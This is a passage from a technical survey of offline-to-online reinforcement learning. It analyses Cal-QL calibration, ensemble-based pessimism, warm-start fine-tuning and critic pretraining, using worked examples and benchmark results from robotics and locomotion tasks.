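In the earlier example, a state had two actions worth 10 and 6, and CQL estimated their values at 2 and 1. If the behavior policy is worth 7 in that state and the pretrained policy almost always chooses the better action, calibration raises that action's estimate to at least 7.

If the agent now keeps trying the action worth 6, that action's estimate rises toward 6 as before but never reaches 7, so the good action still has the highest estimate.

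A third action worth 8 can still overtake the good action if the agent doesn't try the good action in the meantime. With the same halfway updates, the third action's estimate rises from 1 to 4.5, then 6.25, then 7.125, which ranks it first after three trials. The policy then earns 8 instead of 10, a 20 percent drop, even though the critic was calibrated throughout.

Calibration therefore guards against falling below the reference policy, but not against falling below the pretrained policy. The difference between the two is small if offline training did little more than imitate the data. If it improved a lot on mediocre data, most of that improvement is unprotected, even though it was the reason for the offline training.

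The floor also doesn't correct estimates that are too high, such as the inflated value in the earlier two-state example. A single lucky return can similarly inflate an estimate, and might temporarily raise the estimate for the action worth 6 above 7.

### Two sources of regret

Nakamoto and colleagues also analyze cumulative regret. In each round, they add and subtract the critic's highest estimate in the starting state $s_0$:

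$$\text{Reg}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s_0) - \max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a) - V^{\pi^k}(s_0)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}.$$

The first sum is large when the critic's values are too low, and the second when they are too high. In the example, with a policy that always takes the highest-rated action, one round looks like this:

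| Situation | Highest estimate | True value of that action | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL at the start | 2 | 10 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| CQL after trying the action worth 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 6.5 | −2.5 | 4 |
| Cal-QL at the start | 7 | 10 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Cal-QL after three trials of the action worth 8 | 7.125 | 8 | 2.875 | −0.875 | 2 |

The two parts can cancel, as they do in the first and third rows. The floor limits miscalibration to $V^{*} - V^{\mu}$, which is 3 per round here. If pessimism also keeps the overestimation at or below zero, regret can't exceed 3 per round.

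The informal version of their theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \tilde{O}\Big(\min\Big\{C^{\mu} H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal{F}|},\;\; K\,\mathbb{E}[V^{*}-V^{\mu}] + H\sqrt{d_{\mu}K\log|\mathcal{F}|}\Big\}\Big).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate critics. The "bilinear rank" $d$ measures how complicated the errors of these critics can be, and $d_\mu$ is the same quantity for the calibrated critics. The coefficient $C^{\mu}$ is large if a critic can fit the dataset well and still be wrong where the best policy goes. $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

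The first bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, $K$, so the average regret per round shrinks. It resembles an earlier bound by Song and colleagues for learning from offline and online data without pessimism, but its coefficient is no larger and may be smaller. The second bound includes a term that grows in proportion to $K$. With a gap of 3, that term rises from 300 after 100 rounds to 30,000 after 10,000, while the square-root term grows only tenfold. The second bound is therefore useful mainly when the reference policy is close to optimal or fine-tuning is short.

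The theorem is about an idealized algorithm, and its assumptions are strong:

- Episodes have a fixed length, and the offline dataset has as many samples per time step as there are online rounds.
- In every round the algorithm refits the critic to all the data, then raises each value to at least the reference policy's exact value.
- The candidate critics never exceed the true values of the policy used for comparison, and this set always contains the functions that the updates call for. The proof thus assumes pessimism, and Nakamoto and colleagues leave the exact connection to CQL's penalty to later work.
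- The critic starts at zero everywhere, so pretraining enters the analysis only through the dataset.

Because of that last assumption, the theorem has little bearing on the first steps of fine-tuning a real pretrained policy online. The proof also has a gap at the end. It derives the first bound for runs in which the critic's values mostly exceed the reference, and the second bound for all other runs. This supports the larger of the two bounds, but the smaller one needs an argument that the appendix doesn't supply.

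Even if the theorem holds as stated, it limits only the total reward lost across rounds, so a method could meet the bound and still have one disastrous round. The bound also doesn't cover harms other than lost reward.

*Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) includes an analysis that assumes a limit on how often the reference critic is wrong, whereas calibration only sets a minimum for the critic's values. Under this assumption, the critic differs from the optimal values on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the state-action pairs visited, whatever policy the agent follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent then meets such a pair at a given time step in at most $2\rho K + \log(H/\delta)$ of $K$ rounds.

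### Results on eleven tasks in 2023

Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with nine other methods on four AntMaze datasets, three Kitchen datasets, three Adroit tasks and the pick-and-place task, with six runs for each. The table gives normalized scores before and after fine-tuning, and average regret over the online steps, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Task | CQL score | Cal-QL score | CQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
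|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, diverse | 25 → 87 | 33 → 95 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| AntMaze large, play | 34 → 76 | 26 → 90 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| AntMaze medium, diverse | 65 → 98 | 75 → 98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| AntMaze medium, play | 62 → 98 | 54 → 97 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Kitchen partial | 71 → 75 | 67 → 79 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen mixed | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen complete | 13 → 34 | 22 → 68 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
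| Adroit pen | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Adroit door | 22 → 88 | 35 → 92 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Adroit relocate | 6 → 69 | 3 → 98 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Pick-and-place | 50 → 97 | 49 → 99 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Average | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

IQL had the next lowest regret, at 0.38, and its average score rose from 50 to 69. Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the eleven tasks.

Cal-QL's lead over CQL in average final score is uneven across tasks. Pen alone accounts for about 40 percent of it, and without pen the averages are about 90 for Cal-QL and 77 for CQL. Pen, relocate, and the mixed and complete Kitchen datasets together account for 85 percent of the lead. The methods are practically tied on the two medium mazes.

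On the pen task, CQL didn't recover within the 300,000 online steps, while IQL improved from 88 to 92 and matched Cal-QL's regret of 0.11. This suggests that the problem was CQL's value estimates rather than the task. Cal-QL started online training 24 points higher than CQL, so its floor on value estimates had already made a difference during offline training. Part of its lower regret than CQL comes from that better start.

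When Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then dropped its pessimism by continuing with SAC on old and new data, the average score fell from 42 to 29. Scores still reached 98 on both medium mazes but ended between 0 and 6 on the Kitchen tasks. Removing the penalty keeps it from lowering values further, but the online phase still starts with the values it has already lowered.

Results on locomotion tasks were less favorable to calibration. Over 15 datasets, CQL improved from 0.66 to 0.96 on average and Cal-QL from 0.60 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is expert level. Average regret was 0.12 for CQL and 0.17 for Cal-QL. Both methods got worse on a walker dataset that mixes medium and expert episodes, with Cal-QL falling from 0.96 to 0.77 and CQL from 1.00 to 0.56. Final scores can't show the cause, but Cal-QL's drop shows that a calibrated method can lose pretrained skill.

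### Why narrow datasets benefit most

The floor matters only where CQL would have pushed values below it. Nakamoto and colleagues used two datasets for the medium-sized AntMaze to test when this happens. One was the benchmark's "diverse" set, with random starting points and goals. They made the other with a scripted controller that always moved the ant from the same start to the same goal.

On the diverse data, CQL and Cal-QL learned similar values and performed about equally well, and Cal-QL's floor was active at almost no transitions. On the narrow data, CQL's values were much too low. Its performance fell as these values rose at the start of fine-tuning, and it never recovered. Cal-QL's floor was active at many more transitions, and its performance did not drop.

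There are probably two reasons for this. A controller that reliably reaches the goal earns high returns, so the floor is high. Narrow data also leave more actions unrecorded, so the network's errors are more likely to push the estimates below the behavior policy's true value. A broad dataset from a wandering policy has low returns, so the floor is low. If the behavior policy in the earlier example were worth only 1, CQL's estimate of 2 for the good action would already be calibrated and Cal-QL would behave exactly like CQL, though the critic could still switch to the action worth 6.

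The floor therefore gives the least protection when offline training has produced a good policy from poor data. The mixed Kitchen data partly depart from this pattern. They contain no complete solution, yet Cal-QL finished 30 points ahead of CQL, so even returns from partial successes can provide a useful floor.

### Later tests of Cal-QL

*FORCE* (2026) still uses Cal-QL in the offline stage of training robot policies that take images and language instructions. It adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, because training a policy only against a critic learned from limited data can be unstable.

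Later work also found conditions in which calibration isn't enough. In the clearest case, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned without offline data, and Cal-QL still lost performance. This can happen because the definition of calibration sets a lower bound on values only at states in the dataset. The first online episodes lead to other states, whose low values then enter the targets.

Zhou and colleagues removed the pessimism during online training and first collected some data with the pretrained policy. With this setup, initial critics from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL worked about equally well on three Kitchen datasets, with a small advantage for Cal-QL on one of them. Given the same start and the same amount of initial data, SAC learned much faster than Cal-QL. Calibration corrects the level of the values, but continuing the penalty online still slows learning.

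The reward design also affects how well Cal-QL fine-tunes a policy. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), Cal-QL made the pretrained policy worse in two Kitchen tasks, although Nakamoto and colleagues had reported gains on the benchmark's versions. The study used its own datasets and a binary reward instead of one that accumulates over subtasks. Switching to the accumulated reward in the "complete" task reduced the decline in one configuration and turned it into a gain in another. The study's explanation is that accumulated rewards provide a richer signal for learning. The floor on value estimates may also play a part, because an unfinished attempt that earns nothing has a recorded return of 0, and a floor of 0 provides no protection.

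de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, used Cal-QL only for pretraining and then switched to SAC. They kept offline data in half of every batch and began with 5,000 transitions from the pretrained policy. Cal-QL still lost performance at the switch in Kitchen, as did IQL and TD3+BC. Along the straight line between the network weights before and after fine-tuning, the reward fell and then rose again. Training need not follow that line, but a two-dimensional projection of the actual path also passed through weights with low reward. Since SAC has no floor, this experiment tests a calibrated critic as a starting point and leaves open how Cal-QL would have done had it kept running.

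Correctly scaled values also have limited value if the critic evaluates the wrong policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that started with the same pretrained policy but either a pretrained or a randomly initialized critic. On six robot manipulation tasks, the pretrained critic helped little or not at all, and on several it slowed learning. Even when the starting policy succeeded nearly every time, its critic gave the highest values to somewhat different actions than the critic of the final policy after online learning did. The paper pretrained its critics with ordinary temporal-difference learning, so it did not test Cal-QL, but even an exactly calibrated critic would have to change as the policy improved.

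### Calibrating without a reference policy

SMAC, de Lara and Shkurti's own method, does without a reference value. It shapes how the critic's values change from one action to the next. Taking the logarithm of SAC's formula for the optimal policy and differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^{*}(a|s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\nabla_a Q^{*}(s,a).$$

The critic's slope should point toward actions that a good policy chooses more often. SMAC estimates this direction with a diffusion model trained on the dataset and conditioned to imitate successful episodes. It then penalizes the critic wherever its slope differs from the estimate, up to a scaling factor learned for each state. Away from the data, values rise toward recorded actions, which replaces CQL's uniform downward push on values.

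Adding a constant to all values in a state leaves every slope unchanged, so this penalty does not determine their level. SMAC still moved to SAC without a drop in performance on all six tasks, and on four of them its regret was 34 to 58 percent lower than the best competing method's. This suggests that the shape of the critic can matter as much as its scale. However, SMAC also uses a different optimizer to stabilize offline training, which may explain part of the result.

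Other researchers adjust the strength of the pessimism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that CQL can run with a fixed α, often between 1 and 10, or with one that adapts to the gap between the values of unrecorded and recorded actions. A gap above a chosen threshold raises α, and a smaller gap lowers it. Nakamoto and colleagues used the adaptive version in AntMaze. Because this version controls only the gap, the penalty can relax while all the values are still far too low. For example, estimates of 2 and 1 have the same gap as estimates of 10 and 9.

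*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns α during training. An inner step updates the critic with the current α, and an outer step then adjusts α using an objective that favors higher values for the policy's actions and a lower CQL penalty. Another term discourages sudden changes in the average value, which would be useful at the start of fine-tuning, when CQL's values jump. But the method is for offline training, and its objective doesn't tie the values to observed returns.

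*UNIQ* (2026), another offline method, varies the caution from state to state, which a single α can't do. It measures how uncertain its value estimates are, checks that measure against held-out data, and lowers the estimates more where uncertainty is high. However, the states an agent first meets online are often unfamiliar, so *UNIQ*'s rule would make their value estimates especially low, which is what sets off the downward spiral.

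*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, for a correction applied after training that brings a critic's predictions into line with its temporal-difference targets. The correction needs neither a reference policy nor known returns. The hopper experiment measured how well the corrected critics predicted value offline, across eleven policies and 20 random splits of the data. It did not include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether such a correction would prevent a performance dip.

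## Using ensembles to set the degree of pessimism

CQL and Cal-QL make the critic cautious by adding a penalty to its training objective. Another approach is to train several critics, called an ensemble, and set the degree of caution through the rule that combines their estimates. Researchers can relax the caution at the first online step by changing this rule, without repeating the offline training.

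### How disagreement becomes caution

The critics start from different random weights, and some methods also train each one on its own random subset of the data. Where data is plentiful, training pulls all the estimates toward the same value. Elsewhere, the estimates depend on the starting weights and on how each network extrapolates, so they tend to differ. Their spread therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty.

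Suppose five critics rate two gripper movements. Movement A is common in the data and movement B is rare.

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.63 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 3.41 |

A common family of rules takes the mean $m$ and adds a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

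$$m(s,a) + \kappa\,\sigma(s,a).$$

A negative $\kappa$ makes the rule pessimistic and a positive one makes it optimistic. The preferred movement depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5 | 2 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5.4 | 3.6 | A |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | B |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 6.6 | 10.4 | B |

The preference changes at $\kappa \approx -0.36$. Taking the minimum has no setting like $\kappa$, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is about 1.5 below.

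The rule usually also enters the critics' training targets, where its effect accumulates, so even a slightly cautious rule can produce very low values. If it lowers the value of every next state by 0.1, each target passes the reduction back to the previous step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reduction approaches 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01, or 9.9, on a long task.

### Averaging critics that are already pessimistic

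In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) train five CQL agents independently on the same dataset, then take a plain mean of the five critics and merge the five policies into a single normal distribution. Online, they drop CQL's penalty and train the merged agent with SAC, using a replay scheme that favors old transitions similar to the new ones.

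The pessimism in this method comes from the CQL pretraining. Averaging protects against a single critic that overestimates the value of an untried action. If four critics estimate the value at 2 and one at 9, the mean is only 3.4.

To test whether pretrained pessimism helps, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same half-cheetah policy with either a CQL critic or one trained without pessimism. On data from a random policy, the two agents performed similarly at first. On a mixture of medium and expert data, the agent without the pessimistic critic lost its initial skill, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Starting with pessimism did not limit later performance. After a million steps the two agents performed about equally well, except on the random data, where the pessimistic one did better.

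Their main ablation compared one, two and five critics, and performance improved as the number of critics increased. They also tested whether the critics rated actions the agent had actually taken above random actions in the same states, and the ensemble did this better than a single critic. This is easier than what fine-tuning requires, because a policy update usually compares the current action with similar ones.

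The method did not prevent the early loss of performance in every case. Lee and colleagues acknowledge some initial instability on narrow datasets after they drop the penalty. On three simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, the agent needed about 200 episodes to recover its initial score.

### Loosening the combination rule online

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *ENOTO*, start with a strict rule and relax it when online learning begins. The main version of their algorithm has four steps:

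1. Train CQL offline with ten critics, using the minimum of their estimates in the targets.
2. Switch to SAC online, keeping all ten critics but dropping CQL's penalty.
3. Replace the minimum with a milder rule, which takes the lower estimate from each of the 45 possible pairs of critics and averages the results.
4. Add SUNRISE, an existing method that weights the training targets according to their uncertainty.

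In the five-critic example, the pair rule gives 5.6 for A and 4.6 for B. A still ranks first, but its lead is only 1, compared with 3 under the minimum, so B needs less evidence in its favor to overtake A.

Zhao and colleagues tested these steps on nine locomotion datasets. Switching from CQL to SAC without the larger ensemble made training unstable and reduced performance. With ten critics and the minimum rule, the collapse disappeared, but learning was still slow. They then compared five rules for the online phase:

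| Rule for the targets | Result online |
|---|---|
| Minimum of all ten | Stable, but slow on the half-cheetah and walker |
| Mean of all ten | Excellent on the half-cheetah, unstable on the hopper and walker |
| Randomly weighted average | Similar to the mean |
| Minimum of one random pair | Fast and mostly stable |
| Average of the minimum over all pairs | Fast, and slightly more stable than one random pair |

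The mean was not pessimistic enough for two of the three simulated bodies. Of the three exploration methods tried in the last step, SUNRISE gave the best overall return. A method that chose actions by an optimistic upper estimate of their value did best on the hopper but improved slowly on the other two.

These tests left out expert datasets, which Zhao and colleagues consider rare in practice. In the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, which started from expert data, a method that used ten critics and switched from CQL to SAC still lost performance. That method came from a workshop paper by Zhao's group, so the two results concern closely related algorithms. The ensemble seems to protect a mediocre starting policy better than an excellent one.

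### Acting on a sample from the belief

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue against committing to either pessimism or optimism, because neither always works well for actions with only a few recorded trials. Pessimism can keep the agent from ever trying the best action, and optimism can hurt performance by leading it to try a bad one.

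Their solution is Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments given the data. It samples one environment from this distribution and takes the action that would be best in it. The probability of choosing an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best. In the example, A has the highest value under two of the five critics and B under the other three, so if all five are equally likely to be right, the agent chooses A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent.

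For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, Hu and colleagues bound the regret after $T$ online steps:

$$\text{BayesRegret} \le c\sqrt{d^3H^3\iota}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}+T}-\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the size of the offline dataset, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $c$ a constant and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. The coefficient $C$ is large if the data miss states the best policy might visit. With $N/C = 10{,}000$, the bracket is about 0.5 after 100 steps, compared with 10 without offline data. After a million steps it is 905 compared with 1,000, so the data give the largest proportional reduction at the start. By contrast, a purely pessimistic agent's regret can keep growing in proportion to $T$, and an optimistic agent's loss on the first step need not shrink as the dataset grows.

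Bayesian regret is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible, so the agent can still do badly in the actual one. If B is really worth 2 and A is worth 6, choosing B 60 percent of the time earns 3.6 on average, which is 40 percent less than always choosing A would earn. This shortfall lasts until the agent's beliefs change.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which agents repeatedly chose among actions that gave a reward of 1 or 0. Thompson sampling matched the pessimistic agent early on and the optimistic one in the long run. An agent that gradually moved from pessimism to optimism did badly on every schedule they tried.

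Their practical algorithm, BOORL, approximates the posterior with an ensemble. Offline, it trains several TD3+BC agents, each on a random subset of the data. Online, every agent proposes an action and rates it with its own critic. The program then picks agent $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(Q_i(s,a_i))}{\sum_j \exp(Q_j(s,a_j))}$$

and carries out its action. All the agents then train with TD3, without the cloning term, on batches of half old and half new data.

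This formula can differ greatly from the theory because it favors agents with high estimates. If each of the five critics in the example proposes the movement it rates highest, the program chooses B more than 99 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, since the formula has no parameter to adjust for it. When all the values lie between 0 and 1, the choice is much closer to an even draw.

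Over 21 benchmark tasks and 200,000 online steps, BOORL gained a total of 698 normalized points, compared with 392 for Cal-QL. About a third of BOORL's gain came from three datasets collected by random policies, where the starting agent had little performance to lose. On the Hopper expert dataset, BOORL's score fell from 111.5 to 109.2.

The main ablation covered nine locomotion datasets. Replacing the ensemble with a single TD3+BC agent that switched to TD3, while keeping the offline data in the batches, lowered the final score on all nine, by a median of 15 points. Keeping the ensemble but discarding the offline data lowered the score by only about 2 points on average. This is good evidence for the ensemble, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule, because the ablation didn't test an ensemble that chose its actions another way.

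### Exploring with one policy and keeping another

In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing one level of caution by training two policies. An optimistic policy collects the online data. When the online steps are used up, a pessimistic offline algorithm trains a second policy on all the offline and online data, and they evaluate that one.

The optimism comes from a novelty bonus instead of an ensemble. The program trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and adds the prediction error to the reward. The error is usually large in unfamiliar states, so the bonus encourages the agent to visit them. The second policy trains on the task reward alone.

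A toy task shows why this can help. An agent has to reach an apple behind a wall, and all the demonstrations take the longer route over the wall. Fine-tuning with IQL stays near that route. With a large novelty bonus, the agent also finds the way under the wall, but it keeps exploring and performs worse than IQL. A pessimistic policy trained on the data this agent collected learns the shortest route, although no single recorded attempt follows it from start to finish.

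On six Adroit and Kitchen tasks, retraining raised IQL's average score from 67 to 84. Cal-QL's average rose from 66 to 75 with a budget of 250,000 steps, though its score on the partial Kitchen dataset fell from 85 to 72. In the main ablation, Mark and colleagues replaced IQL with TD3 for retraining on the same data. TD3's value estimates exploded and it learned no useful policy on either of the two tasks tested, so the second policy does need pessimistic training.

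This separation protects the final policy but not data collection. The pessimistic policy doesn't collect the data, so its good score can hide many failures by the exploring policy. In two locomotion tasks without offline data, retraining produced a successful policy in some runs where the exploring policy had never reached the goal. That is acceptable in simulation, but a real robot would have made all those failed attempts. Training a better policy afterwards also can't undo a breach of a force limit during exploration.

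### When more critics make learning worse

Wang and colleagues report in their main text that ensembles could prevent performance degradation but often prevented learning too. Their supplementary experiments are less encouraging. They pretrained policies with InAC and fine-tuned them with different numbers of critics, using the minimum of the critics' estimates in the targets. On the half-cheetah and walker, agents with ten critics quickly lost performance and did not return to their starting level within 700,000 steps. Agents with two critics also had a severe early drop, but they learned faster and reached better policies. On the hopper, larger ensembles did better, though the early drop remained.

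The value estimates may explain this. On the half-cheetah and walker, the ten-critic estimates were far too low, changed more when fine-tuning began and took longer to settle, as one would expect from a rule that gets stricter with each added critic.

When Wang and colleagues used the median instead, the estimates stayed in a reasonable range and learning was faster with ten critics than with fewer. Whether adding critics helped or hurt learning therefore depended on the rule for combining their estimates, but in these tests the early drop didn't shrink with either rule.

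These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that using the minimum of ten critics was slow but stable. The offline algorithms differ, and a critic pretrained with CQL may start from a better ranking of actions. Choosing the rule in advance is also difficult because the estimates should be close to the policy's true return, which is usually unknown offline.

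### When the critics agree and are wrong

Disagreement among an ensemble's critics is only a proxy for their error. In the earlier two-state example, a familiar action was worth 5, and an alternative led to an unrecorded state worth 2. Suppose five critics estimate that state's value at 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. Taking the minimum gives the alternative a target of 0.99, so the agent keeps the familiar action.

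If the five estimates are instead 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10, taking the minimum gives a target of 7.92, and training can push the alternative above the familiar action. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation hardly helps, because the target falls below 5 only if the multiple is more than five.

Critics can agree like this for several reasons. They usually have the same architecture, so they may extrapolate in similar ways. They also share the gaps in the dataset, since random subsets can't supply a transition that nobody recorded. Wang and colleagues trained all the critics toward a shared target, so any error in it reached every critic. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work that recommends training the critics independently, without shared targets. That removes one source of agreement but leaves the gaps in the data.

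The opposite problem occurs when the critics agree on values that are too low. CQL's penalty acts on every critic in an ensemble, so all five might assign a value of about 1 to a good but untried movement. The standard deviation is then close to zero, and even an optimistic rule gives the agent little reason to try the movement. Detecting either mistake requires comparing the ensemble's estimates with returns from real episodes, which for an untried action means letting the agent take it.

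## Collecting warm-up data or replacing the critic

Before updating its pretrained policy, an agent can run it online for a few thousand steps and record which states it reaches and what returns it earns from them. Some researchers use this period to correct the critic learned offline, while others discard that critic and train a new one.

### Warm-start RL

Zhou and colleagues built their method, warm-start RL (WSRL), around this interval. It has four steps:

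1. Pretrain a policy and a critic offline, usually with Cal-QL, and copy both into the online agent.
2. Discard the offline dataset and start with an empty replay buffer.
3. Run the frozen policy for 5,000 steps and store the transitions without training on them.
4. Unfreeze the policy and train it with SAC, without a pessimistic penalty or an imitation term.

In the last step, the program trains ten critics, with four critic updates and one policy update per environment step. Each target uses the lower estimate of two randomly chosen critics. In AntMaze, Zhou and colleagues use the highest of the ten targets instead, and they suspect that the maze tasks need more optimism.

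The warm-up should prevent the downward spiral in the critic's values. The frozen policy mostly stays near states covered by the offline data, where the critic is less pessimistic, so the transitions it collects give more reasonable targets. In AntMaze runs with warm-up, the values did not collapse, and the temporal-difference error on the offline data stayed small.

A simpler explanation would be that any extra data prevent overfitting. If training started with an empty buffer, then after 100 steps the critics would have used each stored transition about a thousand times, compared with about 20 times after a 5,000-step warm-up. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by filling the buffer with random actions, which barely helped. Their other ablations changed one part of the method at a time:

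| Change to WSRL | Result |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | Worse, or much more variable, in three environments |
| 5,000 random actions as warm-up | Hardly better than an empty buffer on two Kitchen datasets |
| 5,000 transitions from the offline dataset as warm-up | Similar on Adroit, slightly worse in Kitchen, much worse in AntMaze |
| Warm-up of 1,000 steps | Sometimes unstable, or worse in the end |
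| Warm-up of 20,000 steps | Slower improvement on the mixed Kitchen data |
| No pretrained policy | Much worse in Kitchen |
| No pretrained critic | Slower in AntMaze, little difference in some other domains |

The third row suggests that the warm-up data have to come from the states the agent is about to visit. In AntMaze, most of 5,000 randomly drawn transitions lie far from the route to the goal.

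In seven tasks with no offline data available during fine-tuning, WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance than CQL, IQL and Cal-QL. The closest competitor, JSRL, lets the pretrained policy begin some episodes before the learning policy takes over. JSRL matched WSRL on Adroit but did much worse in AntMaze and Kitchen.

### Letting the critic catch up

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) analyzes why the critic needs time before the policy changes. Its policies were trained in a simulator instead of on a fixed dataset, but the problem at deployment is similar because the critic receives data it was not trained on.

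They consider the critic's parameters that would best fit the current replay data and the distance $\|e\|$ between those and the actual parameters. Each critic update shrinks the distance to at most a fraction $q$ of what it was. After $M$ critic updates, the next policy update differs from the one a settled critic would have produced by at most

$$\beta_\pi \,\|C\|\, q^{M}\, \|e\|,$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic's parameters. If $q$ is 0.95, one critic update leaves 95 percent of the distance, four leave 81 percent and twenty leave 36 percent. The program can therefore limit the damage with more critic updates per policy update or a smaller policy learning rate. Data that fit the critic better from the start make $\|e\|$ itself smaller.

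As and colleagues tested these choices in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. They found that learning could become unstable without a warm start, with only online data in the buffer, or when the policy and critic were updated together. Their stable recipe uses retained or warm-up data, delays policy updates, sets a low policy learning rate, and restores the optimizer state and target network. WSRL already delays policy updates, keeps the optimizer state and, in simulation, uses a policy learning rate one third of the critic's. Some of its stability may come from these settings, which the warm-up ablation did not change.

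The bound doesn't rule out a dip, because a critic that has settled on the data in the buffer can still misjudge untried actions.

### The remaining dip

WSRL's performance still drops right after the warm-up, when the policy starts to learn. Zhou and colleagues found this by testing it every 2,000 steps over the first 50,000 steps in six environments. WSRL recovered much faster than CQL and Cal-QL did without offline data. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim fast recovery, but the drop would still be a problem for anyone who needs every early episode to match the pretrained policy. Their experiments didn't measure constraint violations.

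Warm-up also depends on a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. On a version of the Adroit relocate task where Cal-QL pretraining failed almost completely, WSRL never learned. On the complete Kitchen data, where Cal-QL reached only 15 percent, WSRL made some progress but performed poorly. In such cases, most warm-up episodes fail. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that badly pretrained networks can be harder to retrain than new ones.

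### The peg-insertion comparison

On the real robot, collecting the 5,000 warm-up steps took 11 minutes. Another seven minutes of training, about 3,000 steps, raised the success rate from 13 of 20 trials to 20 of 20. The comparison method, SERL, learned from scratch with the same recorded transitions in its replay buffer. After 50 minutes and 20,000 steps, it succeeded in none of 20 trials. The arm often stalled in positions the data did not cover, or hovered near the hole without attempting an insertion.

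This is strong evidence that pretraining saved robot time, but weaker evidence for the warm-up itself, because SERL had no pretrained policy and Zhou and colleagues report no robot run of WSRL without warm-up. Fifty minutes was also a short trial for SERL, which they say takes over an hour to solve this task without human help. The 18 minutes exclude the time spent recording the dataset, which involved 20 expert demonstrations and human corrections.

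### A critic for the wrong policy

WSRL keeps the offline critic, but its ablations show a clear benefit from doing so mainly in AntMaze. Dong and colleagues found little or no benefit from critic pretraining in six simulated tasks, which ranged from lifting a block to solving a puzzle by pressing buttons in the right combination. The result also held with 20 updates per environment step instead of one, and with a second online algorithm.

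Their explanation is that offline training estimates the values of the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning needs the values of the policy it will eventually produce.

Suppose a robot can insert a peg by a slow route of 50 steps, where the pretrained policy succeeds 90 percent of the time, or by a fast route of 20 steps, where it succeeds half the time. With a reward of 1 for inserting the peg and $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect critic for the pretrained policy assigns 0.54 to the slow route and 0.41 to the fast one. If fine-tuning makes both routes reliable, their values become 0.61 and 0.82, so the fast route should rank first.

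To measure the mismatch, Dong and colleagues counted how often each critic rated the online-trained policy's actions above the starting policy's. The gap between critics was modest, and they tried to close it offline in three ways, each of which pushed the policy toward actions the critic rated higher. None improved fine-tuning or narrowed the gap.

The wrong target explains why any head start fades, but it doesn't fully explain why a random critic, which has no information about either route, does about as well from the beginning. Dong and colleagues point to a second problem that helps explain this. A single policy produces a narrow range of actions, and a critic trained on its rollouts gives nearly the same value to every action in a state. The critic therefore learns how promising the state is but little about which action to take. Demonstrations that all succeed probably make this worse,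 since they contain no failures for comparison.

### Warm-up data from several policies

Dong and colleagues therefore vary the warm-up data. Their method, Initialization via Policy Ensemble, trains several extra policies by imitation on the same demonstrations, using different random seeds or subsets of the data. It then runs these policies and the original one, and adds their transitions to the replay buffer. With no extra policies, the procedure is an ordinary warm-up.

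Fine-tuning performance averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pretraining and also exceeded that of a randomly initialized critic. In another experiment, the researchers kept the total number of trajectories fixed and varied the number of policies that produced them. Performance generally rose with more policies, and five extra policies worked best. The variety of the data therefore matters as well as the amount, although the results come from only three runs per setting.

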